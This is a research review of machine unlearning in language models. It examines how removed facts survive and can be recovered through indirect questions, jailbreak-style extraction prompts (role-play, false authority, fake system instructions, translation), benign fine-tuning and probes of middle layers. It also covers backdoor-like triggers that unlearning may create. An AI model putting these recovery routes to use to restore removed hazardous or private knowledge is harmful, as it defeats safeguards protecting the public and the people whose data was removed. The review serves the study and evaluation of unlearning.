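### When the model can work it out

A correct answer to an indirect question shows a failure of unlearning only if the model needed the forgotten fact to produce it. *Breaking Chains* (2024), which studies unlearning across linked facts, gives the example "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" A model can answer this by combining the facts that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he was born in Pretoria.

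Suppose developers want a model to forget where Musk was born but keep everything else about him, including that he grew up in South Africa and attended Pretoria Boys High School. A model retrained on data without his birthplace could still make a good guess from those facts. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
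| Where was Elon Musk born? | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO? | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| In which country is the city where Tesla's CEO was born? | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On the direct question, the unlearned model is less likely than the retrained one to answer "Pretoria", because it has learned to avoid an answer that it could reasonably have guessed. When the second question leaves out Musk's name, the probability of "Pretoria" rises to 60%. Inference from retained facts accounts for 35 points of this, and leakage accounts for the other 25. Skow and colleagues' residual access, $R$, is $(60-35)/(85-35) = 0.5$, so the unlearned model keeps half of the probability that the original model gained from training on the birthplace.

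The third question tests for the same city indirectly, by asking which country it is in. All three models answer "South Africa", because Musk's upbringing is enough to suggest it. So this question can't be used to detect leakage, even though the path from Tesla to Musk to Pretoria to South Africa looks like a demanding test.

Shah and colleagues' results have this weakness because RWKU includes no retrained model. A model trained without any pages about Stephen King could still learn from pages about Stanley Kubrick's film of *The Shining* that King wrote the novel, so it might answer the Jack Torrance question legitimately. But the same pages would also let it answer "Who wrote *The Shining*?", so inference can't easily explain why unlearned models did better on the indirect questions. Some of the correct answers may be legitimate, but their increase with each added fact still looks like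 form dependence.

Invented subjects reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A model that has never seen TOFU's Tae-ho Park might still guess from his name that he comes from Seoul. TOFU's retrained model can be used to measure how often such guesses succeed, but Shah and colleagues don't report its scores on their questions.

Not everyone accepts that inferred answers are harmless. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* collects the related facts a model still holds, along with its confidence in each, and has other language models judge whether the forgotten fact follows from them. It finds that existing tests tend to overestimate forgetting. By this standard, guessing Musk's school could count against the unlearned model even if a retrained model would guess the same.

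The two standards suit different purposes. Jia and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular records, which they associate with privacy, from removing knowledge, which they associate with copyright and safety. The retrained model is the natural comparison for removing a record's influence, but it may be too lenient for removing knowledge, because a model that can deduce a dangerous method is no safer than one that remembers it. Privacy can also require removing knowledge, since someone who wants their home address removed gains little if the model can still deduce it. *Breaking Chains* acknowledges that there is no settled answer to how many linked facts a model should forget.

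Erasing the supporting facts as well would close the indirect route, but it would also take away knowledge that the model should keep. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, try to reduce this conflict between forgetting and retaining. Their method first looks for weights that maximise

$$L_f - \beta\,\text{Sim}(\nabla L_f, \nabla L_r)$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget set and the retain set, and Sim measures how closely their gradients point in the same direction. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for overlap. The method then lowers the loss on the retain set while trying to stay at a point where the first objective has levelled off.

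On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, OFMU reached a forget quality of 0.41 with Llama 3.2 1B, against 0.02 for NPO. Forget quality is a p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one, and a value below 0.05 usually means that the test detects a difference between them. OFMU also scored 0.60 on general performance, about the same as the retrained model's 0.59, while NPO scored 0.46. But forget quality uses TOFU's own questions about the forgotten authors, so a high value doesn't rule out reaching the same facts through a chain of other facts.

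## What do deliberate extraction attempts and further training recover?

A little further training restores most of what many unlearned models seem to have lost, even when the new data contains none of the missing answers. Prompts designed to extract forgotten facts also work, but their success is harder to measure because some tests count a missing answer as a wrong one and others count wrong answers as leaks.

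### A 1,750% increase that ended below chance

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones. The target questions were WMDP's biology and computer security questions and a broader set of biology questions from MMLU. For each combination, they looked for a model that scored below 20% on the target questions but still did reasonably well on general tests.

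They then put five worked examples from another subject before each question, translated the question, replaced its technical terms with everyday words, or turned it into a poem. Worked examples and translation helped most.

The Llama model unlearned with LLMU had the largest relative increase, 1,750%. Its accuracy on the security questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below both the 25% expected from guessing among four options and the original Llama's 46.6%.

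A model can score below chance if it often gives no valid answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered, so readers can calculate how many it answered. The table shows Llama's results before and after the most effective change for each test.

| Method and test | Overall accuracy | Share of questions answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
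| LLMU, security | 1% → 18% | 2% → 38% | 51% → 47% |
| LLMU, WMDP biology | 3% → 37% | 5% → 77% | 59% → 49% |
| LLMU, general biology | 12% → 40% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% |
| RMU, security | 6% → 16% | 18% → 60% | 34% → 27% |
| RMU, WMDP biology | 11% → 21% | 36% → 70% | 30% → 30% |
| RMU, general biology | 14% → 38% | 40% → 89% | 34% → 42% |

The changes mainly made the models answer more often. When the LLMU models did answer, they were right about half the time or more, so they had kept much of the knowledge and stopped using it. The RMU models were much closer to guessing. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the models may have answered the easier questions and because Doshi and Stickland chose the best result from many tests.

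Further training had a far larger effect. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. In 11 of 12 cases, accuracy returned to within two percentage points of the original model's or exceeded it, and in the other it came within five. Usually, 100 steps were enough for this recovery. The LLMU model that had scored 3% on WMDP's biology questions scored 73% after fine-tuning, compared with 71% before unlearning.

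Some of those web pages may have covered biology, and there was no control model to measure how much a model could learn from them. But if the training had just restored the habit of answering, the score would have risen only to about 25%. The model is unlikely to have learned the rest so quickly from random web pages.

### Eight kinds of attack on two invented authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the model to forget two of TOFU's author profiles, covering 40 questions, using NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The eight kinds of attack included role-play, false claims of authority, hypothetical questions and partly completed text. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much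 of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Model or method | Forget quality | Attack success, average of eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

RMU did worst on both measures. SimNPO had the best forget quality and NPO resisted the attacks best, but the gaps in attack success among the top three are small enough to be due to chance. The high forget quality is also weak evidence that the unlearned model matches the retrained one, because it is a p-value and a test on 40 questions can easily miss a real difference.

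Gupta and colleagues did not test their attack on a retrained model, so there is no way to tell how many of its successes were guesses. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the model might have guessed from his surname.

The automatic scoring was also wrong on three of the ten responses that one of the researchers checked by hand. In one, the model said Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the answer still scored 0.739. The judge also missed a correct answer that scored 0.190. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

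Other answers are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Some knowledge clearly survived, but the success rates of 73% to 84% probably overstate how much.

It is also unclear how much the adversarial wording contributed. Prompts that used false authority or fake system instructions succeeded about 87% of the time, but the "direct" prompts, which were closest to ordinary questions, succeeded 78% to 83% of the time. The same judge's scores on TOFU's unchanged questions would show whether the model leaked answers to those too.

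Two results seem to contradict earlier tests. The "multiple choice" attacks were the least successful, although this format exposed a lot of unlearned knowledge in ORT's tests. The published example offers no options, so it is a different task from ORT's. Translation was one of the most effective changes Doshi and Stickland tested, but here it recovered little, with 33 of 1,116 responses counting as leaks. Part of the reason may be that Doshi and Stickland used multiple-choice questions, while Gupta and colleagues scored written answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. A correct answer in Arabic would share no words with an English reference.

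### Training on text that lacks the answer

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on excerpts that contained some of the answers, so their results could not distinguish relearning from ordinary learning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to avoid this problem, and one of those experiments used keyword replacement.

Researchers first trained Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels, along with questions and fan discussions about them. They then made the model unlearn this material using labels generated by Eldan and Russinovich's method. Finally, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the forget set and fine-tuned the unlearned model on a sample of what was left, which still mentioned Hermione's friends.

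One test question was which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The original model answered "Hermione Granger", the unlearned model answered "Emily", and after further training the unlearned model answered "Hermione Granger" again. Further training recovered her name in more than 70% of tests when unlearning had been light, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

A similar experiment used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors. The researchers picked one book by each author and removed every question and answer that mentioned it from the extra training data. The model still recovered some of the missing titles, again with a success rate above 70% after light unlearning. As a control, the researchers trained a Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU on the same extra data. It produced none of the titles, so the unlearned model could not have learned them from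 that data.

That control would not work for Hermione, because an ordinary Llama 2 can already identify her. But the extra text never contained her name, so the model must have learned it before training on that text.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether training on general facts could bring back exact passages. They made a model memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on facts that GPT-4 had written about the main characters. The table shows how closely the model's continuations of 15 short passages matched the novel.

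| Method | ROUGE after unlearning | ROUGE after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on other changes | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The score before unlearning was 0.84. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and restoring its performance on the retain set. In one example, the unlearned model only repeated fragments of "Hedwig", so part of the recovery was a return to normal sentences, but that can't explain the exact wording. When an ordinary Llama 2 was trained on the same facts, its score barely moved, from 0.145 to 0.141.

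How much relearning recovers depends on the training text and the type of question. After unlearning with gradient ascent, a model trained on gibberish stayed at 25% accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, while training on general text about related subjects raised accuracy to 48%. After unlearning with RMU, training on related text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original model's 52%, but the average quality of written answers rose only from 1.9 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.9 for the original model.

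A simpler experiment suggests how a missing word can return. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model produced "Mark" again, because unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them. If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, 17 steps of this training recovered it in every test. When it had appeared only once, the training never recovered it.

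Other text worked less well. Lists of women's names, which included neither "Anthony" nor "Mark", recovered the pair in 20% of tests. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in 9%, the same rate as gibberish. The women's names had the same list format as the forgotten text, so the form of the new data may matter as well as its subject.

### Sentence structure matters more than subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested the effect of form directly. An earlier set of tests, BLUR, had suggested that relearning depends mainly on how closely the new text's subject matches the forgotten one. But BLUR's data sets differed in size, so models trained on some of them received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every data set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. For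 the Harry Potter questions, Latin filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

Their main experiment used a Llama 2 7B model that had learned all of TOFU and then unlearned ten authors. The test questions gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. Yoon and colleagues compared two sets of extra training data:

- **Same subject:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote.
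- **Same structure:** questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

They measured structural similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1, s_2)}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The same-structure data had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the same-subject data had 0.23. This formula compares characters rather than grammar, but the same-structure data was also much more similar by two measures based on parts of speech.

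| Steps of further training | Names recovered, same subject | Names recovered, same structure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Training the unlearned model on the same-structure data recovered most of the forgotten authors' names, although that data contained none of them. The same-subject data did contain the names, but training on it recovered none. Neither dataset recovered any names from a retrained model, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten authors, but the pattern also held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and for the smaller Phi-1.5.

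Further training can recover the names partly because unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names themselves. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening of an answer and left out only the name, a gradient-ascent model filled in about 90% of the names correctly. Training on similar sentences restores the phrasing, and the model can then produce the name.

Refusal tuning and DPO were even more fragile. They suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but nearly all the names came back within a few steps of same-structure training.

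Yoon and colleagues found the same effect with Harry Potter. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget ten trivia questions about the series, then trained it on either paragraphs about the characters or trivia about other stories, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. The paragraphs had little effect, even though they contained at least partial answers to five of the ten questions. The trivia about other stories sometimes raised the scores to the original model's level or above, despite containing no answers.

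In a further experiment with a biochemistry passage, training on text structured like the forgotten passage restored far more than training on text structured like the test questions. The trivia practice may have simply made the model better at answering trivia, but this result makes that kind of explanation less likely in general.

### A method that resists prompts but not retraining

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a method that resists prompts much better. It makes the model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain, up to a fixed threshold, and repairs damage to the retain set between these steps. The table compares BLADE with other methods on Llama 3.2 1B after unlearning 200 TOFU questions. The automated attack, tested on 25 questions, adds a short piece of text that a program has adjusted to draw out the answer.

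| Method | Answer probability, original question | Success of two jailbreak prompts | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 1.5% | 2% | 8% |
| PDU | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| NPO | 25% | 13% | 32% |
| RMU | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| SimNPO | 85% | 55% | 28% |

The methods rank in the same order under jailbreak prompts as under ordinary questions, so much of the jailbreaks' success may reflect knowledge that was already easy to reach. SimNPO had barely made the model forget anything, although Gupta and colleagues' SimNPO model had a forget quality of 0.999. Different settings may explain some of this discrepancy, but it is another reason not to rely on forget quality alone.

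BLADE's answer probability is also far below the retrained model's 13%. BLADE sometimes produces meaningless strings of characters when asked about the forgotten authors. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this safer than a convincing wrong answer, but a model never trained on the forgotten authors would not behave this way. An observer could even use the difference to identify which subjects the developers had tried to erase.

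One pass of training over the forget set reversed much of BLADE's unlearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine general performance, answer probability and ROUGE into one score. BLADE's score fell by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for PDU. It had been about 0.82, so it ended near 0.25, roughly what SimNPO scored without any further training.

This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than Hu and colleagues' results, because the training data contained the answers. A model that had never seen the answers before would have learned some of them too, and the researchers had no retrained model for comparison. They also ran each test only once.

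BLADE's design gives a clearer reason to doubt that it removes knowledge. It trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a developer can switch the added weights off and get the original model back. But the original weights still contain the knowledge, and anyone who has the two sets of weights separately can recover it the same way.

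### Why retraining is better evidence, and when it matters

A successful prompt may supply part of the answer or make a lucky guess more likely, and trying many prompts or sampling the same one repeatedly gives the model more chances to guess. In a good relearning experiment, the question stays the same before and after training, the new data lacks the answer, and a control model trained on the same data can't produce it. If the unlearned model then answers correctly, the knowledge was almost certainly in its weights. A prompt can provide equally strong evidence if it recovers something nobody could guess, like the 27-word sentence, but relearning can reveal knowledge even when every prompt has failed.

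A failure to relearn is less informative. The knowledge may be gone, but the new data may also have had the wrong structure, or unlearning may have damaged the model too badly for a short training run to repair.

Neither test matters much for someone asking a hosted chatbot ordinary questions, because they can't change the model's weights and have no reason to write adversarial prompts. If the aim is to stop the chatbot from volunteering a person's address or reciting a novel, how often it does so in normal use matters most to this user. The operator can also filter questions and answers, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a defence against relearning.

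Retraining matters when developers publish a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it. Someone could restore the forgotten knowledge deliberately, and Yoon and colleagues point out that a filter for forbidden subjects would miss harmless-looking data with the sentence structure needed to do this. A company could also restore the knowledge without knowing it by fine-tuning an unlearned model on its own customer questions, and the model might then reveal forgotten facts to users who asked ordinary questions.

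## Why does the forgetting stay tied to particular words?

Unlearning changes the probability of particular tokens after particular stretches of text. The more similarly the network represents another question about the same fact, the more the change carries over to it, but it carries over poorly when the answer uses different tokens. This follows from how training works, and experiments support it well. Researchers have also suggested that facts survive in the middle layers, that words from the forget set trigger the forgetting, and that protecting other knowledge keeps the changes narrow. The evidence for these causes is less complete, and some published failures of unlearning may result from too little training.

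### What the training objective leaves out

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each token in the forget set given the text before it. If the forget set contains "Harry Potter's best friend is Ron", the loss depends on how likely "Ron" is after "Harry Potter's best friend is", not on whether the model can still answer "Whom does Hermione marry?" Gradient ascent can change the model's responses to prompts outside the forget set only as a side effect, even when those prompts are about the same fact.

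Keyword-replacement unlearning has a better target, but its labels also cover only the text of the novels. They specify a generic token for each position in that text, and none covers a trivia question. Shankar and colleagues add that gradient ascent starts a new course of training from the finished model rather than reversing the original training, which leaves most of the internal representations intact.

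### A toy output layer

A simple model in which unlearning changes only the output layer shows how far the side effects reach. The layers below turn a context into a vector of activations $h$, each token $v$ has its own weights $w_v$, and the token's logit is the dot product $w_v \cdot h$. If every $h$ has length 1, the dot product of two contexts' vectors is 1 when the vectors are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

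To lower the logit of "Ron" in context $h_1$, training moves that token's weights against the gradient, which is $h_1$ itself:

$$w_{\text{Ron}} \leftarrow w_{\text{Ron}} - \eta h_1$$

Here $\eta$ is the total size of the steps. In another context $h_2$, the logit of "Ron" therefore changes by

$$-\eta\,(h_1 \cdot h_2)$$

The label "A" has its own weights, which this update does not touch.

In the invented example below, the right token starts with a logit of 9 in every context and competes with one wrong token, whose logit stays at 5. Unlearning uses $\eta = 6$.

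| Context | Similarity to $h_1$ | Right token | Its logit | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question used in unlearning | 1 | "Ron" | 9 → 3 | 98% → 12% |
| Close rewording | 0.9 | "Ron" | 9 → 3.6 | 98% → 20% |
| Distant rewording | 0.3 | "Ron" | 9 → 7.2 | 98% → 90% |
| Multiple choice | 0.3 | "A" | 9 → 9 | 98% → 98% |

Unlearning weakens the model's answer to the close rewording almost as much as its answer to the original question, but it weakens the answer to the distant rewording only a little and the multiple-choice answer not at all. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* found roughly the same two patterns, in which forgetting fails to transfer between tasks and to tokens that training never suppressed.

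### Where the probability goes

Real gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of a token's probability, which depends on every logit. The update then affects all tokens:

$$w_v \leftarrow w_v - \eta\,(1_{v=\text{Ron}} - p_v)\,h_1$$

The term $1_{v=\text{Ron}}$ is 1 for "Ron" and 0 for any other token, and $p_v$ is the token's current probability. In the earlier example, "Ron" has a probability of 73%, "Hermione" 27% and "a" about 0.2%. In the original context, the logit for "Ron" therefore falls by $0.27\eta$, while the logit for "Hermione" rises by almost the same amount and the logit for "a" rises by only $0.002\eta$. The most likely alternative gets most of the increase, and it is often another correct answer.

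In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect and show that it also applies to whole answers. They sampled answers from a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on TOFU and grouped them by probability. A language model judged the most probable fifth to be closest in meaning to the correct answers. Unlearning with either gradient ascent or NPO at first made these alternative answers more likely. NPO continued to favour them, and the final answers from the model unlearned with NPO were much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's.

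In one example, the original model answered that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO reduced the probability of that answer from 98% to 6%, but the model still said, "She mainly writes in English." English is an easy guess, so this example alone is weak evidence. The comparison with the retrained model is stronger evidence because it allows for guessing. Wang and colleagues likewise list the survival of reworded answers as one of two causes of poor generalisation.

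Keyword replacement should be less prone to squeezing because the replacement label determines where the probability goes. If the label is "a", the same calculation lowers "Ron" by $0.73\eta$ and "Hermione" by $0.27\eta$, and raises "a" by $0.998\eta$, so both names lose probability. But the changes still run along $h_1$, a context from the novels, so their effect on a trivia question depends on how much the two contexts have in common.

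### What a deep network adds

In a real model, unlearning also changes the layers below the output, which all tokens share. Li and colleagues use a formula from Ren and Sutherland's work on fine-tuning to describe how one small training step changes the log probability of an answer:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the loss's push on each logit, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for softmax. The kernel, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how similarly two sets of logits respond to changes in the network's weights. In the toy layer, $\mathcal{K}$ is $h_1 \cdot h_2$ for the same token and zero for different tokens. In a deep network, it can be nonzero for different tokens, because a change in a shared layer can affect both "Ron" and "A".

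The toy model implies that multiple-choice answers survive completely, but in ORT's tests gradient ascent weakened them, though less than the matching fill-in-the-blank answers. The formula is also an approximation for a single step, and it assumes that the kernel stays nearly constant, which becomes less plausible over many steps.

Depth also affects which parts of the representation change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on forget-set text and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions and hardly changed them along the others.

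Their theory explains why such changes are easy to reverse. The share that relearning restores along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If relearning restores 90% of the change along one direction, it restores only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The major directions are common to many texts, so they probably carry more about phrasing and general subject than about any single fact. If so, unlearning mostly changes how the model talks about the subject. That would fit the finding that relearning on sentences with a similar structure brings names back, but Xiao and colleagues measured variance and recovery, not what each direction means.

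### Answers that survive in the middle layers

If unlearning mostly alters the last steps of the computation, the answer should still appear in earlier layers. Researchers can check this by converting a middle layer's activations into a ranking of tokens, usually by applying the model's output layer to them directly. Wang and colleagues used a similar method for UGBench to track the correct answer through the layers. They found that it still rose to a high rank in the middle layers after unlearning, and they name this as the other cause of poor generalisation. Their evidence is narrow, because the main analysis covers only gradient ascent and a closer analysis covers only two questions.

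*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tested this more broadly by freezing each unlearned model and training a new output layer on the activations at each depth, using 80% of the forget-set questions. The new layers then answered the other 20%. For most unlearning methods, they recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own outputs revealed on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, but the output layer trained three layers before the last gave the correct answer, 2005.

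The test format also mattered. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, the RMU model scored 31%, closer to guessing than the NPO model's 43%. But RMU leaked more when the new output layers had to write answers freely. It had looked robust under earlier linear probes that only chose between options.

The paper's theory shows how an output layer can hide even a clearly encoded fact. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a fact has no effect on the output if the activations encode it along a direction that the output layer turns into an equal change in every logit.

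Training a new output layer on the forget set can teach that layer something about the subject, and the experiments compare unlearned models with the original model, not with one retrained without the forget set. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be newly learned or guessed. Still, together with the linear probes of the Harry Potter model, these results make it likely that many unlearned models retain usable information.

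Surviving knowledge makes a leak possible, but it does not by itself explain why the forgetting depends on how a question is worded. A model could compute "Ron" in its middle layers and then suppress it at the end for every wording, so something else must tie the suppression to particular wordings.

### Forget-set words as triggers

One possible explanation is that unlearning accidentally turns particular words into backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as an unusual word, and then to produce an output the attacker chose. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning has a similar effect. The clearest case is RMU, which trains the model to produce a fixed random pattern of activations on forget-set text. The model learns to scramble its activations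 when it reads forget-set words, which keeps it from using knowledge it still has.

If this is right, a word from the forget set should also disrupt a model's answer to a harmless question. Dang and colleagues tested this with Zephyr 7B models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material. In general-knowledge questions from MMLU, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. This left the right option in place, and an out-of-place wrong option should, if anything, make a question easier.

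| Type of method | Versions tested | Loss of accuracy relative to the original model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting activations (RMU and variants) | 3 | 19% to 30% | 23% |
| NPO, SimNPO and DPO | 6 | 28% to 58% | 43% |

The original Zephyr scores about 58% on ordinary MMLU questions, so a 58% relative loss leaves a model at about the level of guessing. Results from the RMU variants also support this explanation. If a forget-set word adds random noise of variance $s^2$ to the activations, the output should shift randomly with covariance $s^2J^\top J$, where $J$ describes how strongly the output responds to the activations. A larger random target should therefore do more damage, and accuracy did fall as Dang and colleagues increased the target's size. Pan and Wang found that a few biology questions ruined an RMU model's later answers on other subjects, which also fits the explanation.

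This is good evidence that forget-set words disrupt unlearned models. But the account explains form dependence only if removing those words also brings the forgotten knowledge back, which Dang and colleagues did not test. Other results give the account limited support. When Wang and colleagues disturbed individual words in forget-set questions, models were most sensitive to the subject's name. But in Doshi and Stickland's tests, replacing technical terms with everyday words recovered less of WMDP's content than translation or worked examples did. In Shah and colleagues' tests, aliases made little difference.

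Keyword replacement seems an especially direct way to create triggers, since it trains a model to continue text containing "Harry" as if it said "Jon". Such triggers could explain the Harry Potter model's losses on questions about the films and English mythology. Yet Shostack's prompts do not fit a simple trigger. The model revealed nothing when he described the boy under the stairs without naming him, and its clearest leak came from a prompt that used the full name "Harry Potter". Ten or so prompts are too few to show whether the name acts as a trigger, and nobody has run Dang and colleagues' test on the released model.

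### Learning a fact from one wording or several

The way a model first learned a fact also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same invented facts in different forms and then tried to remove some of them. Their main dataset has 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." Some models saw one sentence per fact, and others saw three paraphrases of each. A third group saw three versions of a short biography that combined all the facts about each person.

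Learning was already tied to wording before any unlearning. A Llama 2 7B model trained on one sentence per fact gave the right completion a probability of 95% in that sentence but only 47% in an unfamiliar paraphrase. With three paraphrases in training, the probabilities were 92% and 68%.

The researchers then applied gradient ascent or task vectors with increasing strength and compared how fast the model lost the target facts and the facts it should keep. They tested both sets of facts with wordings that neither the original training nor unlearning had used. Their score is the area under a curve that plots retained knowledge against target knowledge, each as a share of its starting level. A score of 1 would mean the model lost all the target facts before it lost any others, and 0.5 means it lost both sets at the same rate. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent when it used one new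 wording of each target fact.

| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence each | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Three paraphrases each | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Biographies | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Biographies, forgetting whole people | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Paraphrases helped a little. Wu and colleagues report that paraphrases matched or beat single sentences in 44 of 48 comparisons, but half of those comparisons use a score that favours models that knew more to begin with, because it isn't scaled to each model's starting knowledge. On the scaled score, paraphrases matched or beat single sentences in about four-fifths of cases. A plausible reason is that several wordings lead the model to store a fact in a form they share, so a change made through one wording affects the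 others. In the toy model, the dot products between the wordings' contexts would be larger.

Biographies had a larger effect. When a biography mixed target facts with others, gradient ascent removed both at about the same rate. Weaker learning doesn't explain this, since these models scored about as well on unfamiliar wordings as the single-sentence models did. Forgetting everything about a person helped, and so did writing the biographies as strings of separate sentences. Task vectors showed the same pattern, so the evidence that entangled text hinders selective forgetting is fairly strong for these two methods.

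The work of Wu and colleagues is harder to apply to Harry Potter. Fans have retold the plot in many ways, which should make forgetting easier, but the facts in the novels are as closely connected as those in a biography. Wu and colleagues also studied facts that models had learned in fine-tuning, and models may store facts from pretraining differently.

### The cost of protecting other knowledge

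Developers have a reason to prefer narrow changes because they want the model to keep its other abilities. In the toy layer, for example, suppose the retain set includes a sentence about the film director Ron Howard, in which "Ron" is the right word. Its context $h_r$ has a similarity of 0.8 to $h_1$. The original update would lower the logit of "Ron" there by 4.8 and its probability from 98% to 31%.

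To avoid this, training can use only the part of $h_1$ at right angles to $h_r$:

$$h_1 - (h_1 \cdot h_r)\,h_r$$

This removes what the two contexts have in common. If the rewordings share some of it, the update also loses some of its effect on them. Suppose the close rewording has a similarity of 0.8 to $h_r$ and the distant one 0.3. If training takes larger steps so that the probability of "Ron" still falls to 12% in the original question, its probability ends at 42% in the close rewording instead of 20%, and at 95% in the distant one instead of 90%. The sentence about Ron Howard is unaffected.

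Wang and colleagues likewise argue that, in real models, methods forget only superficially to preserve performance. UGBench can't test this well because it adjusts all the methods to have similar general performance. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) allows a rough check, with results from Llama 3.2 1B after unlearning 5% of TOFU. These results combine a worst-case score across paraphrases of the forgotten questions with the loss on paraphrased questions that the model should still answer.

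| Method | Worst-case score on forgotten questions | Loss on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | – |
| GradDiff | 68.6 | 15.8% |
| SimNPO | 54.6 | 9.6% |
| NPO | 47.5 | 10.6% |
| ATWU | 37.5 | 13.6% |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 97.3% |

JensUn was the only method that removed the forgotten answers under every paraphrase, but it also destroyed nearly all the related knowledge. Its MMLU score didn't fall, so a general multiple-choice test would have missed the damage. Among the other methods, those that forgot more didn't always do more damage. GradDiff forgot the least but did more harm than NPO.

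*DUSK* (2026) is a test set whose documents mix facts unique to the forget set with facts that also appear elsewhere. The nine methods it tested often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared facts or failed to forget the unique ones. All this is consistent with the idea that protecting other knowledge narrows the forgetting. A direct test would vary only the strength of that protection and measure how much survives in each wording, which neither comparison does.

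### Are the methods just undertrained?

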